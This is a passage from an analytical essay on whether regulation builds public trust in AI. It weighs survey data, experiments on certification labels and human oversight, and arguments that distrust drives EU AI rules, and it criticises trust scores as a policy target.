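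Although other measures are falling, the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also reports more optimism than concern across 37 countries. Both findings measure optimism, and a person can be optimistic about AI without being willing to depend on it.

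Companies don't seem to wait for public trust either. Among EU businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8.1 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Finland had the second-highest share, at 37.8 per cent, although Finns were the least willing to trust AI of the 47 populations in the Melbourne study. About 40 per cent of both Danes and Italians were willing to trust AI, but 42 per cent of Danish firms used it, compared with 16.4 per cent of Italian firms. Managers buying AI consider whether it will be profitable, and may not consider their customers' opinion of it.

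Researchers in the Melbourne study asked the 27 per cent of employees who never used AI at work why they didn't. Of these, 58 per cent said that AI tools were no help in their job or that they didn't need them, and 12 per cent said that they didn't trust them. Greater trust might therefore turn about three employees in a hundred into users, and perhaps fewer, since people could give several reasons.

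The best support for the adoption argument comes from a Eurobarometer survey, one of the polls the EU runs in its member states. The European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) lists privacy or data protection (39 per cent), wrong information (36 per cent) and ethical problems or misuse (32 per cent) among the concerns holding Europeans back from using AI. Better AI could remove all three. But people often name a respectable worry when a pollster offers it to them, and the survey doesn't show how many would use AI more if the worry went away.

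### Do stricter rules make people trust AI?

Gillespie and colleagues found that people who think their country's rules on AI are adequate are much more likely to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67. In their statistical model of what leads people to trust AI, the strongest influence (0.62) combined a belief that existing safeguards are sufficient with confidence in the organisations that use AI. Expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and worry about its risks (−0.08) were weaker influences.

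The model is about people's opinion of the rules, which can have little to do with the rules themselves, so it supports regulation less strongly than it seems to. Four countries are examples of how far the two can differ.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Think current rules are adequate | Rules on AI at the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 73% | No general AI law |
| China | 68% | 69% | Binding rules on generative AI, with compulsory registration |
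| Japan | 28% | 23% | No general AI law |
| Finland | 25% | 23% | EU AI Act in force, but hardly any of its duties applied |

Trust and satisfaction with the rules go together in every row, but neither corresponds to how strict the rules are. India, which had no AI law, was the most satisfied of the 47 countries. The survey can't show how the AI Act has affected trust, because the researchers finished collecting answers a few weeks before the Act's first bans took effect.

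Eighty-three per cent of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic, where the AI Act had been law for months, 5 per cent knew of any. A law that people have never heard of can't reassure them directly, though it could still do so indirectly if it led to better products.

There are several other explanations for a correlation between satisfaction with the rules and trust in AI:

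- People who already trust AI may assume that somebody must be regulating it properly.
- People who trust their government may approve of its rules, and of the technology it promotes, without knowing much about either.
- People in a fast-growing economy may be cheerful about new technology and institutions alike.
- Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a researcher puts to them.

Research on technological risk reviewed by Laux and colleagues suggests that trust and acceptance may not cause each other, and that both may instead express a general liking or dislike of the technology. Pew's figures are consistent with this. In Greece, 62 per cent of people who feel mostly excited about AI trust the EU to regulate it, compared with 30 per cent of those who feel mostly worried, although both groups live under the same rules.

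The Melbourne model can't rule any of this out, because the researchers assumed the direction of each effect and all the answers came from one questionnaire. The comparison over time is a little more informative. Between 2022 and 2024, people's average rating of the rules did not change while their trust in AI fell, so their view of the rules can't explain the fall.

### What experiments add

Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system if certain assurances were in place. Eighty-four per cent agreed for laws and policies, 84 per cent for a human's power to override the system, and 74 per cent for a check by an independent third party. These questions resemble an experiment, but the researchers did not change one thing and see whether people responded.

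Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and nobody showed them a regulated system and an unregulated one to compare. Nearly every assurance on the list scored between 82 and 86 per cent, which suggests that many respondents were simply agreeing that safeguards are good. The independent check scored lowest, although it is the only assurance on the list designed so that the public does not have to take the company's word.

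The experiment closest to what a government might do tested a certification label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2023, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 people about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label showing that the AI had been audited raised both trust and willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. In separate interviews with 12 people, labels eased worries about personal data more than worries about how well a system performs.

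The situations were imaginary, so the label gave people no way to tell a good system from a bad one, and it might have raised trust in a poor system just as much. This matters for the EU's CE marking, which on hiring software will mean only that the seller checked its own product.

In an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021, Naomi Aoki found that people trusted AI-drafted nursing care plans more when she assured them that humans were still involved in the decision. The experiment tested the effect of that assurance, not how closely anyone reviewed the plans. A care planner who approves 60 plans an hour is still "involved", but is probably not reading them.

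In 2016 Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would trust a robot in an emergency. The robot guided participants to a room, and then the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. They were a small group in an unfamiliar building, and they may have guessed that the fire wasn't real. Still, seeing the robot fail had no visible effect on what they did.

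All three experiments predate 2025, and two predate ChatGPT, so people who now use AI every day might respond differently. None tested the effect of telling people that the law regulates a system.

A better test for policy would vary both the accuracy of the system and whether it carries an official label. For example, researchers could give patients a program that misses two tumours in a hundred or one that misses ten, each with or without the label. If the label raised trust in both programs equally, it would not help patients tell which was more accurate. If only the more accurate program could carry the label, patients who followed it would be safer. Which of these happens depends on who awards the label and how carefully, which patients can't see.

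### Which parts of trust can law reach?

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues question whether the right rules can shape trust in AI in *Regulating for trust* (2023). They draw on research about trust in automated machines, much of it older than today's AI, to identify 16 factors that affect trust, and consider how far regulation could change each one.

Their analysis suggests that regulation is more likely to influence trust when it controls which tasks AI may perform. A ban on social scoring, for example, means nobody has to decide whether to trust a system that does it. They expect less from measures that make people aware of their complacency, or of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment.

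The AI Act bans some practices outright and requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. On this analysis, the second measure will be less effective, because an overseer at a benefits office, for example, may know that she tends to agree with the software and still agree with it at the end of a long day.

The 16 factors come from a review of existing research, so they are only a guide to what might work. But they make a single target for public trust look crude. If trust depends on all 16 and a government can influence only some of them, its trust score could fall in a year when its policy worked.

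### When distrust comes first

The adoption argument assumes that rules produce trust. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, argue that distrust also produces rules. They divide the regulation of a new technology into five phases:

1. *Laissez-faire*: people start using the technology and officials leave it alone.
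2. *Awareness*: society notices its effects, and existing law starts to apply to it.
3. *Politicisation*: politicians decide that it creates risks that need new rules.
4. *Regulation*: lobbying and debate shape those rules.
5. *Cool-off*: authorities apply and enforce them.

Guitton and colleagues focus mainly on the step from awareness to politicisation, where they think distrust has its effect. One of their historical examples is the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required at least three people to operate a vehicle on the road, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars altogether from 1900 to 1925.

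An analysis of what public figures said about aviation, genetically modified crops, disinformation and AI found that distrust and politicisation went together. The study used a fifth case, the self-service checkout, to try to show that one causes the other, and concluded that distrust was a "probable" cause of the EU's regulation of AI.

The main weakness of this argument is that it sometimes relies on the wish to regulate as evidence of distrust. On this view, regulators who seek rules before anyone can measure the risk betray their distrust. By that standard, distrust will appear wherever there are rules. Politicians can also have other motives for regulating. Guitton and colleagues explain the Swiss ban partly by the wish to protect an existing industry, and the European Commission openly wanted to increase the use of AI.

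The Melbourne survey provides some independent support for the idea that distrust of AI leads people to want regulation. Groups that trust AI more are less likely to want it regulated. Fifty-four per cent of people on high incomes thought that AI needed regulation, compared with at least 72 per cent of everyone else. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the only countries where a majority thought there was already too much regulation, and all four are among the most trusting. But in the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed twice, the share who wanted regulation stayed at 71 per cent while trust fell. If distrust simply produced demand for rules, that share should have risen.

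Demand for AI rules is high in Europe. In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 80 per cent of people wanted AI to be carefully regulated even if this constrained developers, and 15 per cent preferred development without restrictions, according to HTN, a health technology news site.

Guitton and colleagues think that regulation prompted by distrust tends to aim at making the technology trustworthy, and they call this aim misguided. They say that so many connected factors affect trust that trying to influence any one of them is hopeless, and that governments could spend their money better elsewhere. This goes too far if "trustworthy" means accurate and fair, because a law can make a company test its software whatever the public thinks. But it is a good objection to rules that officials judge by how people feel about the technology.

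If distrust creates the political demand for AI regulation, a government that persuaded people to trust AI would weaken support for the rules it relied on to keep AI safe.

### What a trust target would reward

The surveys give little support to the adoption argument. None of them measured the quality of the AI that people were judging, so they offer no evidence that better systems win more trust. The label experiment shows that a label can raise trust whether or not the system is better. Trust and use are only loosely linked, and between 2022 and 2024 the two moved in opposite directions.

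Whether using AI brings benefits also depends on how people use it. In the Melbourne study, 73 per cent of respondents had experienced or seen benefits from AI. But two thirds of the employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said it had caused them to make mistakes at work. More trust could easily make these problems worse.

A government that promised to raise the share of people willing to trust AI from 46 to 60 per cent could do so in many ways, some of which would not change the AI.

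| What the government could do | Likely effect on the survey | Effect on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies fix dangerous faults | Small or slow, since few people would hear of it | Better |
| Publish every serious failure | Trust might fall | Better, if companies are embarrassed into acting |
| Put an official label on products after a company's own check | Trust would probably rise | None, unless the check was thorough |
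| Pay for an advertising campaign | Trust might rise | None |
| Ask about healthcare AI instead of AI in general | Up by about 6 points | None |
| Ask whether AI is "trustworthy" instead of whether people would trust it | Up by about 12 points | None |

An official who had to meet the target would have a reason to start at the bottom of the table, because the most useful measure, publishing failures, could count against her. O'Neill's advice to trust the trustworthy but not the rest leads to a different target. The government could show people pairs of systems, one good and one bad, with the information the public would have, and count how many people chose the better one. Clear, honest information about each product would improve that score, but advertising AI in general wouldn't.
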